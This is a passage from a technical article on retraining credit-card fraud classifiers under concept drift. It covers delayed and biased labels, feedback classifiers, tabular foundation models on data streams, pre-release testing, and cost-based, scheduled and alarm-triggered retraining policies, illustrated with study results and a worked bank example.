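Whichever method the bank chooses, its newest labels don't represent its payments as a whole, because they cover only payments that triggered alerts. A bank with 160,000 payments a day, 100 daily alerts and a label delay of seven days has labels for only 700 of the latest week's 1.12 million payments. More than half of those 700 may be frauds, compared with 0.2% of all payments. They include no ordinary purchases and none of the frauds that the classifier missed.

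Labels for the other payments are more representative but a week old. They can also be wrong, because a payment is labelled genuine if no customer has complained yet. A fraud that the cardholder reports after three weeks therefore enters the training data labelled genuine.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, tested whether to mix investigators' feedback with the complete labels that arrive later. They used 21.8 million European card payments from September 2013 to January 2014 and another 7.6 million from 2014. Each day they trained random forests on feedback from the past 7 days and on complete labels from the 16 days before that, then ranked the next day's payments and counted the frauds among the top 100.

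| Training data | Precision of alerts, 2013 data | Precision of alerts, 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Feedback and delayed labels, pooled | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Feedback only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| One classifier for each, scores averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

For retraining, 700 checked payments were more useful than about 2.6 million with older labels, and training a separate classifier on each set worked best. On the 2013 data, using separate classifiers found about 13 more frauds a day with the same number of investigators. Even so, the best method, limited to 100 alerts a day, caught less than a quarter of the about 304 daily frauds.

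Pooling wastes the feedback because there is so little of it. Each tree in the pooled forest was trained on all the frauds and an equal number of randomly chosen genuine payments. The feedback contained about 300 false alarms, which are the most informative genuine payments because they resemble fraud. At the study's sampling rate, each tree's training sample would include fewer than one of them on average.

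An ensemble of 16 daily models gave a similar result. When the feedback classifier was one of 17 equally weighted members, precision on the 2013 data was 55.5%. Giving it half the total weight raised precision to 68.3%. The weight given to feedback therefore mattered far more than whether the older labels were used in a window or an ensemble.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute the gain partly to faster adaptation. They tested this on three abrupt changes, each created by joining a month of data from 2013 to a month from 2014. Separate classifiers beat the pooled one before and after every change, but their lead grew in only one test, from 3 percentage points to 20. It shrank from 27 to 14 in another and stayed at 13 in the third. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a classifier that specialises in suspicious payments, whether or not anything has changed.

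### Sixteen methods on 50 million payments

*Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection* (Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues, 2021) compares retraining a model with updating it, using more than 50 million online payments from Worldline. The data cover 153 days: 61 for initial training, 7 as a gap to allow for late labels, 15 for choosing settings and 70 for testing. All the methods used the neural network design that Worldline had in production. The retrained models learned from the latest two months with complete labels.

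The table shows 8 of the 16 methods.

| Method | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision of top 100 | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 6.7% | 20.4% | none |
| Retrained every 30 days | 6.5% | 20.2% | 91 s |
| Retrained daily | 10.0% | 22.8% | 95 s |
| Updated every 30 days | 9.7% | 23.3% | 42 s |
| Updated weekly | 10.3% | 23.0% | 10 s |
| Updated daily | 10.2% | 23.2% | 0.5 s |
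| Ten networks, updated daily | 11.1% | 24.4% | 15 s |
| Ten networks trained to differ, updated daily | 11.6% | 26.2% | 21 s |

Daily retraining and daily updating were statistically indistinguishable, but retraining took about 190 times as long. The best method placed about six more frauds in the top 100 than the static model did.

The monthly results are harder to interpret. The retrained and updated models received new data equally often, but updating improved on the static model by three points and retraining did not improve on it. An updated model keeps some of what it learned from older data, while a retrained one sees only two months. Lebichot and colleagues did not test retraining on an expanding window, so updating may have done better because it drew on a longer history. The test period was also long enough for only two or three monthly retrainings.

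Averaging ten networks helped most when the loss included a penalty for making the same predictions. Updating each network on a different random subset of days raised the area only from 11.07% to 11.15%, and the other ways of making the networks differ made results worse. Resetting the network whose scores were most like the others' lowered the area to about 7.7%.

They also tried to remove covariate shift directly by transforming each input in the new data to match its distribution in the original training data. This changed the area by no more than 0.1 points. Matching each input separately doesn't correct changes in the relationships between inputs, and it can erase differences that the classifier needs.

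The study's models used no payments from the seven-day gap, not even those the investigators had labelled. The study therefore does not test whether daily updating would still beat daily retraining if both used a separate feedback classifier. More recent research on learning from data streams has tested label delays on other kinds of data, often with pretrained models, but it does not reproduce how investigators choose which cases get labels first.

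### When the classifier shapes its own training data

When a bank blocks a payment, it may not learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments of a risky kind, of which 100 are frauds. It blocks 90 of the frauds and 90 of the genuine payments. The 820 payments that go through include only 10 frauds.

The true fraud rate for this kind of payment is 10%. It appears to be 1.2% if the bank retrains on completed payments, and 19% if the bank counts every blocked payment as fraud. A model that learned the 1.2% rate would let these payments through, and the losses would return.

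A new model with exactly the same inputs might avoid the wrong average, because it could learn that the completed payments differ from the blocked ones. It would still have no outcomes for the blocked kinds of payment, so it would have to extrapolate.

One solution is to let a random 2% of would-be blocked payments go through and count each of them 50 times in training. In the example, the bank would approve about four such payments, two of them fraudulent, and the weighted total would come back to 100 frauds on average. The bank loses money on the frauds it lets through, and the heavy weights make the estimates noisy unless it collects many such payments. Calling the cardholders instead avoids the losses but takes up investigators' time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered it unacceptable to make investigators check large numbers of uninteresting payments.

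Refused loans cause the same problem for longer, since a lender waits months or years for a loan's outcome. Weighting can't help with groups that the lender always refused, but the lender could approve a small random share of applicants just below its threshold and limit the size of their loans.

People also change their behaviour in response to a classifier. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant with $20,000 in savings and $40,000 of debt, whose score has a weight of 5 for savings and −10 for debt. The applicant can raise the score by using all the savings to pay off debt, even though their net worth stays the same.

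If applicants pay off debt and this makes them more likely to repay a loan, to the extent seen in past borrowers, the change is covariate shift. If they only move the debt to an account that the lender cannot see, their recorded inputs improve but their risk does not, so P(Y|X) changes, which is concept shift. Thieves who split a large purchase into small ones to avoid an alert also cause concept shift.

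Chen and colleagues call a classifier's error on the population that results from its own use its induced risk:

induced risk = P(h(X) ≠ Y), with X and Y drawn from D(h)

Here h is the classifier and D(h) is the distribution after people have responded to it. This figure cannot be calculated directly from old data, because the people in that data were responding to a different model. Retraining on D(h) produces a new classifier, which people then respond to in turn. Research on performative prediction, which studies such loops, shows that repeated retraining can settle on a model that is best for the distribution it produces. The proofs rely on assumptions about how people respond, such as that small changes to the model cause only small changes in behaviour. That may not be true of thieves who abandon a method as soon as it stops working.

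### A fraud study in which retraining helped only a little

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) compared static and retrained models on online payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset. Ozechi trained the static model on the first 60% of the data and tested it on four later windows of 59,054 payments each. Its F1 fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. The four retrained models, each trained on one of the later windows, kept an F1 advantage of 6.4% to 9.5% over the static model, but their performance also declined.

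The advantage is relative and amounts to only about 0.02 in F1. It may also be overstated, because Ozechi tested every retrained model on all four windows, so some results come from payments the model was trained on or from earlier ones. The best F1 in the first window, 0.30, came from a model trained on the third window, which a bank could not have had at the time. The same model scored 0.22 in the last window, compared with 0.20 for the static model, and this test is realistic because the last window came after the training data.

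These models are isolation forests, which learn without fraud labels. They flag payments that random splits of the data easily separate from the rest. If unusual shopping becomes more common, such a model can get worse even though the signs of fraud have not changed. A supervised random forest in the same study had no significant loss in area under the ROC curve.

Ozechi attributes the decline to covariate shift because a statistical test found no change in P(Y|X). The fraud rate also fell, from 4.32% in the first window to 3.75% in the last, which alone would lower precision. If precision and recall both started at 0.27, the fall in the fraud rate would reduce F1 to about 0.26, only a small part of the decline. The study gives a reason to expect retraining to help less when new payments are simply harder to judge, but it provides little evidence about supervised fraud classifiers.

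Ozechi took the five inputs that the old model's explanation ranked highest and replaced them with typical values. This changed a retrained model's score only 72% to 77% as much as doing the same with the retrained model's own top five. A bank that gives investigators reasons for its alerts should therefore generate new explanations whenever it replaces the model.

### Pretrained models that take recent cases as context

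Users can adapt models such as TabPFN, TabICL and Google's TabFM without retraining them, by changing the labelled examples supplied as context.

In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested this on five real and four synthetic data streams, including weather, electricity prices and smart meters but no payments. The pretrained models below used a sliding window of recent labelled cases and ran on graphics processors, while the incremental methods ran on ordinary processors.

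| Method | Mean accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 86.9% | 167 ms |
| TabICL v2 | 86.0% | 58 ms |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 83.8% | 599 ms |
| EvoAutoML (incremental, with automatic choice of model) | 81.0% | 37 ms |
| TabPFN v1 | 80.5% | 103 ms |
| Streaming Random Patches (incremental trees) | 80.3% | 8 ms |
| Adaptive Random Forest (incremental trees) | 79.1% | 6 ms |

Carefully selecting the context made little difference to accuracy. In *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) proposed keeping recent and uncertain cases while removing redundant ones, and reported improvements of up to 27% over older stream methods. Verma and colleagues compared this method with a plain sliding window on the same pretrained model and two of the streams, and found accuracies within 0.3 percentage points of each other.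 Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the pretrained model.

Delayed labels lowered accuracy for every type of method. TabFM stayed ahead on average, but only because it was more accurate to begin with. On the smart-meter data, the selective method's lead over the plain window grew with the delay, which suggests that older examples are worth choosing carefully when recent ones have no labels.

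Fraud would be much harder, because the largest context in the main comparison of context sizes was 1,000 cases. At 160,000 payments a day, that covers about nine minutes of traffic and two frauds. A bank would have to fill the context with several weeks of frauds and a sample of genuine payments, then correct the scores for this artificial mix. For example, if it kept every fraud and 1% of genuine payments, it would need to divide the predicted odds of fraud by 100.

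Pretraining does not make these models immune to shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compared TabPFN v2 with six other models on nine datasets. XGBoost was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The smaller lead makes sense, because the context still shows the right relationship between inputs and labels when only the mix of inputs changes.

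Cheng and colleagues also found that TabPFN v2 favoured the majority class, with a weak F1 despite a competitive area under the ROC curve. This may matter less to a fraud team that investigates the 100 highest-scoring payments. A model can rank payments well but score too few frauds above 0.5, and that team does not use 0.5 as a cut-off.

Newer versions have the same basic weakness. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including TabPFN v3 and TabFM, on home-equity credit, voting and childhood lead exposure. It did not compare them with boosted trees. The researchers report losses of 0.003 to 0.060 in the area under the ROC curve, although their summary by type of pretraining also includes a few small gains. The credit dataset was designed around a change in how common each label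 is, so it is not a clean test of covariate shift. One model needed too much memory to process 37,548 voters with 380 inputs on a 47-gigabyte graphics card without discarding data.

Helli and colleagues built Drift-Resilient TabPFN for data that changes over time. They pretrained it on synthetic datasets in which the causal links between variables gradually shift, and gave it the time period of each case as an input. It raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.749, the next best method's result, to 0.844 on their synthetic tests, but only from 0.820 to 0.822 on the ten real datasets. Its probabilities improved more, with the average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062.

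In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) found that this version did not solve the problem on 14 other datasets. Every shift that harmed the original model also harmed this version, and results got worse on three datasets from image collections. Many of these shifts are not gradual changes over time, so the test goes beyond what the model was built for.

They propose an alarm for pretrained models that needs no new labels:

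1. Set aside some old labelled cases as an anchor.
2. Briefly adjust the model's final layers so that it still classifies the anchor correctly but contradicts its own predictions on a batch of new cases.
3. Record the loss on the anchor. If the new cases resemble the old ones, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the model can satisfy both aims more easily and the loss is lower.
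4. Repeat this with K batches of old cases to find the normal range, and raise an alarm if the new batch's loss is in the lowest share α.

When nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% with α = 5% and K = 99. This guarantee holds only if the bank fixes all settings in advance, which Nguyen and colleagues did not do in their main comparison. Their proof that the loss falls applies only to very large shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. The conflict between the two aims was still weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten, as the theory predicts. Like any alarm that doesn't use labels, this one misses a change in P(Y|X) that doesn't alter the inputs.

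### Testing a candidate before release

A test should reproduce the information the bank would have had on the day of release. Splitting payments at random breaks this rule, because thieves often make several payments in a row with a stolen card. If some of these payments are in the training data and others are in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the same theft.

The bank should train on earlier payments and test on later ones, with a gap equal to the label delay. If labels take ten days, a model released on 11 June can have complete labels only up to 1 June. The test may include investigators' feedback from the gap, but only for payments that the system in use flagged. Inputs built from labels, such as a merchant's recent fraud rate, need the same gap. Repeating the test with several release dates, including one before a holiday, shows whether a good result depends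 on the month chosen.

Results by segment can reveal losses that don't show in the total. In the earlier example, the old classifier had a recall of 60% for online fraud and 80% for in-store fraud. Suppose a candidate reaches 66% online but only 70% in store. With payments split 50:50, the candidate raises overall recall from 61.8% to 66.4%. If customers returned to shops and 95% of payments were in-store, the candidate would catch 68.6% of frauds, compared with 73.1% for the old classifier.

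The bank can then run the candidate alongside the old model on live payments, without letting the candidate make decisions. This reveals missing inputs, slow responses and differences between stored and live data. But investigators normally check only the old model's alerts, so they don't promptly label the payments that only the candidate flags. Comparing the models on the alerts they share would not reveal which is better.

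A fair comparison of the candidate with the old model requires checking the alerts that only one of them raises. If each model raises 100 alerts a day and 70 are the same, investigators have to check 130 a day. If 25% of the candidate's separate alerts are frauds, compared with 20% of the old model's, the standard error of that five-point difference is 3.4 points after ten days, so the difference could easily be chance. After forty days the standard error is 1.7 points, and the difference is fairly convincing. The candidate's overall precision is only 1.5 points higher, because the models share most of their alerts.

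A silent trial cannot show how people respond to the new model, because the model's decisions do not affect them. To measure this, the bank can use the new model to approve or decline payments on a small random group of cards, then compare fraud losses and wrongly declined payments with those on the other cards. It should assign each card, rather than each payment, to one of the models, because a thief whose first payment is declined may immediately try another on the same card.

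## Deciding when to retrain

Training, checking and releasing a new model takes staff time and carries some risk, so the bank needs a rule for when to do it. There are four common policies:

- Fixed schedule: the bank retrains every week, month or year, whatever the data look like.
- Error threshold: it retrains when the error rate on recent labelled cases rises above a set limit.
- Drift alarm: it retrains when a detector such as ADWIN reports a change in the inputs, scores or errors.
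- Cost comparison: it retrains when keeping the old model would probably cost more than replacing it.

Banks can monitor both the model's performance and its inputs. *ChequeMark* (2026), which describes a model for detecting fraudulent business deposits, proposes alerting staff if the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over 30 days, falls by more than 5%, or if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on an important input gives p < 0.01. Staff would then approve or refuse the retraining.

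The bank behind that model has not carried out the plan, and both limits look too sensitive. With a bank's large samples, the test would flag trivial changes. In the study of Belgian card payments, the area under the curve fell by more than half from one test week to the next, so even a 30-day average could easily move by 5% by chance.

### Comparing the two costs

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, derives the limit from costs. The bank should retrain when

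P(shift) > cost of an unneeded update / cost of staying stale

Suppose retraining costs €2,000, and keeping the current model costs €10,000 if a shift has occurred and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of keeping the model is then P(shift) × €10,000, so retraining has the lower expected cost when the probability of a shift is above 2,000/10,000 = 0.2.

A follow-up, Katz's *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), writes the threshold as churn / (churn + wait). This is equivalent to the earlier rule because churn and wait are excess losses, measured against the better choice in each situation. If there has been a shift, waiting costs €10,000 and retraining costs €2,000, so the excess loss from waiting is €8,000. The threshold is again 2,000 / (2,000 + 8,000) = 0.2. Using the full €10,000 as the wait term would incorrectly give 0.17.

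The €10,000 should include only losses that retraining would prevent. If the old classifier is already the best possible, retraining saves nothing, even when the shift is certain. If retraining would prevent 40% of the loss, the saving is €4,000 and the threshold rises to 0.5.

P(shift) has to be a real probability. A p-value won't do, because it ignores how often harmful shifts occur. Suppose a harmful shift begins in 2% of weeks, and a detector raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of a harmful shift is

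0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.25

This is just enough to justify retraining. If the detector raised false alarms in 10% of quiet weeks, the probability would be 0.14 and the bank should wait. Katz suggests assuming a higher starting probability around product launches, price changes and other events likely to change behaviour.

The costs are usually rough estimates, so Katz recommends doubling and halving each one to see whether the decision changes. In the example, changing one cost at a time puts the threshold anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. A bank that puts the probability at 0.6 can therefore retrain without refining its estimates, but a bank that puts it at 0.25 needs better estimates to decide.

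The rule also treats retraining as a one-time decision, but a bank that waits a week can decide again with more evidence. Katz notes that a full analysis would include the value of later decisions, which could change the threshold.

### Forecasting how models will age

The best times to retrain depend on data that the bank has not seen yet. *RCCDA* (2025), which looks for the lowest loss within a limited average budget for updates, points out that finding the optimal policy would require knowing the data's entire future. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore forecast how well present and future models will do. They measure the total cost over T periods as

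total cost = α × (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Test each past model on the labelled data from every later period.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the date of use, the time between them and the size of the shift in the inputs.
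3. Use the regression to forecast the error rates of the current model and of models that do not exist yet, with a range of uncertainty for each.
4. Add up the forecast costs of retraining now and of keeping the current model, including the retrainings that would follow. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower that way.

Using the 95th percentile makes the method cautious about uncertain forecasts. It gave lower costs than using the median on five of six datasets.

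The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall. CARA is an earlier cost-based method, and it chose the schedule from past data.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0.0 | 2.68 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
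| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.0 | 2.78 |

ADWIN triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices, because a drift detector's trigger does not depend on the cost of retraining. That number was too low when retraining was cheap and too high when it was expensive.

Over a range of prices, forecasting had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. The gain from forecasting was 18% on wildlife photographs and 5% on electricity prices, but only 0.3% on the synthetic dataset with covariate shift. It was about 0.1% on a dataset of genuine and fake Yelp reviews, the closest of the seven to fraud detection.

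Regol and colleagues also give a quick way to rule out retraining. If training one period later changes the error rate in any period by at most L, retraining is not worthwhile over T periods when α is above roughly L × T². With L = 0.1 percentage points and 12 periods, that limit is 0.001 × 144 = 0.144. The limit is conservative. On one synthetic dataset, it ruled out retraining only when α was above 0.96, while a schedule chosen with perfect foresight included no retraining above about 0.5.

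A fraud team could use the same approach, measuring money lost instead of the error rate. It would need to keep its old models and run them on later payments. It would also need to allow for late labels, since in the experiments each period's labels are assumed to be available by the next decision.

### Schedules against alarms

Dasari made the largest direct comparison of simple retraining policies, using 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed a limited number of retrainings. A new model replaced the old one only after a delay, during which no other retraining could start.

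The synthetic streams have 10,000 cases with ten inputs, and the relationship between inputs and label changes halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 cases, or recurring, switching back and forth every 1,000 cases. Dasari allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings per stream, with delays of 11, 105 or 520 cases in the main experiments. The other streams have 50,000 cases and come from real records of network attacks and LendingClub loans.

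The table shows accuracy after the change on the synthetic streams, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Before rounding, the schedule beat the error threshold by 8.6 points under abrupt change and 9.8 points under gradual change. It beat ADWIN by 9.0 points under abrupt change and 16.0 points under gradual change. All four differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

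The error threshold and ADWIN did better than the fixed schedule only under recurring change. Errors rise soon after each switch, which prompts these two methods to retrain, whereas the schedule coincides with a switch only by luck. But the threshold's 4.1-point lead was not statistically significant, and on the loan data the schedule came first even under recurring change.

On the network data, the schedule scored 27 points higher than ADWIN under abrupt change. The results on real streams are much less certain than those on synthetic streams because each real stream had only three versions.

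The choice of policy made little difference when the model also learned from each case as its label arrived. On the synthetic streams, accuracy was between 77.1% and 77.4% under every policy, including no full retraining. Dasari set a standard in advance for how large a difference had to be to matter in practice. None of 54 comparisons between policies met it, whereas 44 of 54 did for frozen models.

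### Why the error threshold and ADWIN did badly

The error threshold used up its retrainings before the change. The model's normal error rate was 23.8%, and Dasari triggered retraining when the average over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. The standard error of such an average is

√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) = 0.030

or three percentage points. The threshold was therefore only about one standard error above normal, and an unchanged stream would exceed it in roughly one window out of seven. With a window of 2,000 cases, the same threshold would have been more than three standard errors above normal, though the policy would have reacted more slowly.

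When retraining was quick, the threshold policy retrained an average of 11.7 times before the change and never after it. The three budgets also average 11.7 retrainings, so the policy had used its whole budget before the change came. Its accuracy after an abrupt change was 49.3%, almost the same as with no retraining at all.

With a delay of 520 steps, the policy's accuracy rose to 71.7%, slightly better than the schedule's average of 70.3%, which varied by less than a point between the shortest and longest delays. The schedule's 8.6-point lead therefore came mainly from how badly this threshold did when retraining was quick. The longer delay helped because no new retraining could start while another was in progress, so the policy used its budget more slowly and had some left after the change. A bank could get the same protection by setting a minimum time between retrainings.

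ADWIN had the opposite problem and often left its budget unused. Dasari limited its window to 500 cases and set δ = 0.002. By the basic formula given earlier, two halves of 250 cases each must differ by 23.5 percentage points to raise an alarm.

An abrupt change raised the frozen model's error rate from about 24% to 51%, just enough to trigger an alarm. A gradual change spread the same rise over 1,000 cases. The centres of the window's two halves are 250 cases apart, so their error rates differed by only about seven points, too few to trigger an alarm. Once the transition had passed through the window, both halves had the higher error rate, so there was no difference to detect.

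ADWIN still used 30% of its budget under gradual change, so Dasari's version was probably somewhat more sensitive than the basic formula. A window that went back to the model's release would suit slow changes better.

### When the new model arrives too late

A slow release process can also cause the bank to miss retrainings on a fixed schedule. With 20 retrainings planned in 10,000 steps, one is due every 500 steps. If each takes 520 steps to train and release, the one that starts at step 500 is still in progress at step 1,000. The bank has to skip the retraining due then and start the next one at step 1,500, so only about ten of the 20 take place.

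A weekly schedule with an eight-day release process would likewise become a fortnightly one. The bank can avoid this by releasing each retrained model before the next retraining is due to start.

In Dasari's experiments, the longest delay lowered accuracy under the schedule by less than one point when change was abrupt or gradual, because a few retrainings after a single lasting change were enough. Under recurring change, it lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, because each outdated model stayed in use for half of the next phase.

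Late labels lengthen the delay further. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, add up the whole cycle for a system that tests each new model on live cases in two stages. In their experiments, each label arrived 800 cases after the prediction:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wait for labels and collect training data | 2,690 |
| Test on a fifth of live cases, and wait for labels | 2,300 |
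| Test on all live cases, and wait for labels | 1,400 |
| Total | 6,390 |

If changes come more often than this, the system can't finish adapting to one before the next begins.

A bank can do the same calculation, counting in days. Suppose it needs two weeks of payments made after the change, ten days for their labels to arrive, two days for training, and a two-week trial followed by another ten days for labels. The new model would be ready after 50 days. A six-week holiday season would be over by then, so the bank would do better to adjust its alert threshold or bring back a model trained on last year's holidays.

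Sadeghian and colleagues compared policies on 13 streams, eight real and five made by adding changes to real data. When they counted a retraining as no worse than one wrong prediction, a fixed schedule did best on seven streams, and retraining on ADWIN alarms was best or tied for best on the other six. When they counted a retraining as equivalent to 200 wrong predictions, no ranking of the policies was statistically significant.

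Their results also cast doubt on the idea that retraining on alarms works well when changes recur. On a real stream of insect-sensor data with recurring changes, scheduled retraining was about 5.6 percentage points more accurate than ADWIN-triggered retraining over roughly 452,000 predictions. On a simulated stream with recurring changes, ADWIN-triggered retraining was more accurate by less than one percentage point.

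When retraining took few resources, removing live testing from the paper's own policy improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. These results count only prediction errors and the resources used for updates. A bank may still want the tests because one bad release can do more harm than the average shows.

### What the comparison leaves open

Dasari's results apply most directly to concept shift, because the experiments changed the relationship between inputs and labels, even in the streams built from real data. Under covariate shift, the old labels remain valid, so the gap between retraining and never retraining would probably be smaller.

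The classifier was linear, so the results may not carry over to boosted trees or large neural networks. Every label also arrived immediately. Dasari expects error thresholds and ADWIN to perform even worse when labels are late. Late labels would also weaken the case for learning from every payment.

Well-tuned triggers can beat fixed schedules. In the follow-up paper, Katz simulated a deployed linear regression that stayed frozen while a "shadow" copy kept learning. The trigger was the distance between what the two had learned, adjusted for the deployed model's age. With this trigger, the combined penalty for retraining and worse predictions was on average 32% lower than with the best fixed schedule, and it was lower in all 72 settings that included a change.

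That advantage depended on conditions a bank rarely has. Katz tuned the trigger on simulated histories from the same process that generated the test data, and a new model took effect in the next period. When the assumed cost of retraining was very low, the trigger beat the schedule in only 48 of the 72 settings. CUSUM, an older detector, came within 3% of the new trigger in the main test.

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) argue for selective retraining. They trained a boosted-tree model on real loans issued before 2010 and tested four policies on loans from 2010 to 2018. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibrating the scores at 1.

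| Policy | Average area under ROC curve | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 45 |
| Retrain or recalibrate on drift and poor performance | 0.641 | 12 |

The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the improvement from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. Rahman and Tabassum report one retraining and two recalibrations, which would cost 7 units, but they give a total of 12. That total seems to include the initial training, which they did not count for the policy that never updates.

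This doesn't contradict Dasari, who gave every policy the same maximum number of retrainings. Here the schedule retrained nine times and the triggered policy only once, so the saving may come mostly from retraining less often rather than from better timing. A schedule with one or two retrainings over the nine years would have been a fairer comparison.

The triggered policy also had the benefit of hindsight, because Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds using the same nine years they tested it on. They also assumed that each year's outcomes were known by the end of that year, although a loan can default much later.

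*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining only after an alarm with retraining every month, using forecasts of server load at the bank ING. Retraining after alarms was mostly about as accurate and needed 50% to 67% fewer retrainings, but errors were up to 19% larger where changes were short and sudden.

A bank could also let a program learn when to retrain. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tried this on flight delays and reported an F1 of 0.207, compared with 0.172 for a fixed schedule that updated the model about six times as often. This is weak evidence about retraining policies, because both scores are lower than the classifier would get by predicting a delay for every flight. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so that would give an F1 of 0.298.

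### A worked choice for the bank

A reasonable policy is to retrain a frozen fraud classifier on a fixed schedule, with an extra retraining when an alarm and some new labels justify it. Dasari suggests testing such a combination in future work, so the case for it rests on the arguments above.

The bank first chooses the interval. Suppose retraining costs €2,000, and each week of age adds €250 to the model's weekly losses from missed fraud and false alarms. The bank can estimate the second figure by running its old models on recent labelled payments. If it retrains every T weeks, the average weekly cost is

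2,000/T + 250 × T/2

This is lowest, at €1,000, when T = √(2 × 2,000 / 250) = 4 weeks. Retraining every two or eight weeks would cost €1,250, so the bank doesn't need a precise estimate. Waiting ten days for labels makes every model's training data ten days older, which adds the same loss at any interval and leaves the best interval unchanged.

Next, the bank checks how long its release process takes. If training and approval take seven days, they fit easily within four weeks. If they took 30 days and the bank could prepare only one model at a time, it would have to skip every second retraining and end up with the eight-week interval.

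Now suppose that customers start moving online a week before a new model's release. That model's training data contain no labels from the new mix. By eleven days after the release, an alarm has sounded and the bank has labels for the first eight days of the change. The next scheduled release is 17 days away, but the bank could have an extra model ready in seven.

If the current model is out of date and costs €1,000 a day more than a new one would, the extra retraining saves ten days of losses, or €10,000. Retraining costs €2,000, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the model is out of date is above 0.2. With the detector described earlier, an alarm alone puts that probability at 0.25, which gives an expected saving of €2,500. This is too close to the cost to decide on the alarm alone, so the bank has investigators check a random sample of recent payments. It also trains a quick trial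 model on the labels it has and compares it with the current one on payments not used to train either.

If error rates within each channel are unchanged and the trial model does no better, retraining would save little and the bank should keep to its schedule.

If the trial model would instead save €400 a day, the extra retraining is worth up to €4,000 and the threshold becomes 0.5. If the new labels raise the probability of a real and lasting change to 0.8, the expected saving is €3,200 and the bank should retrain now.
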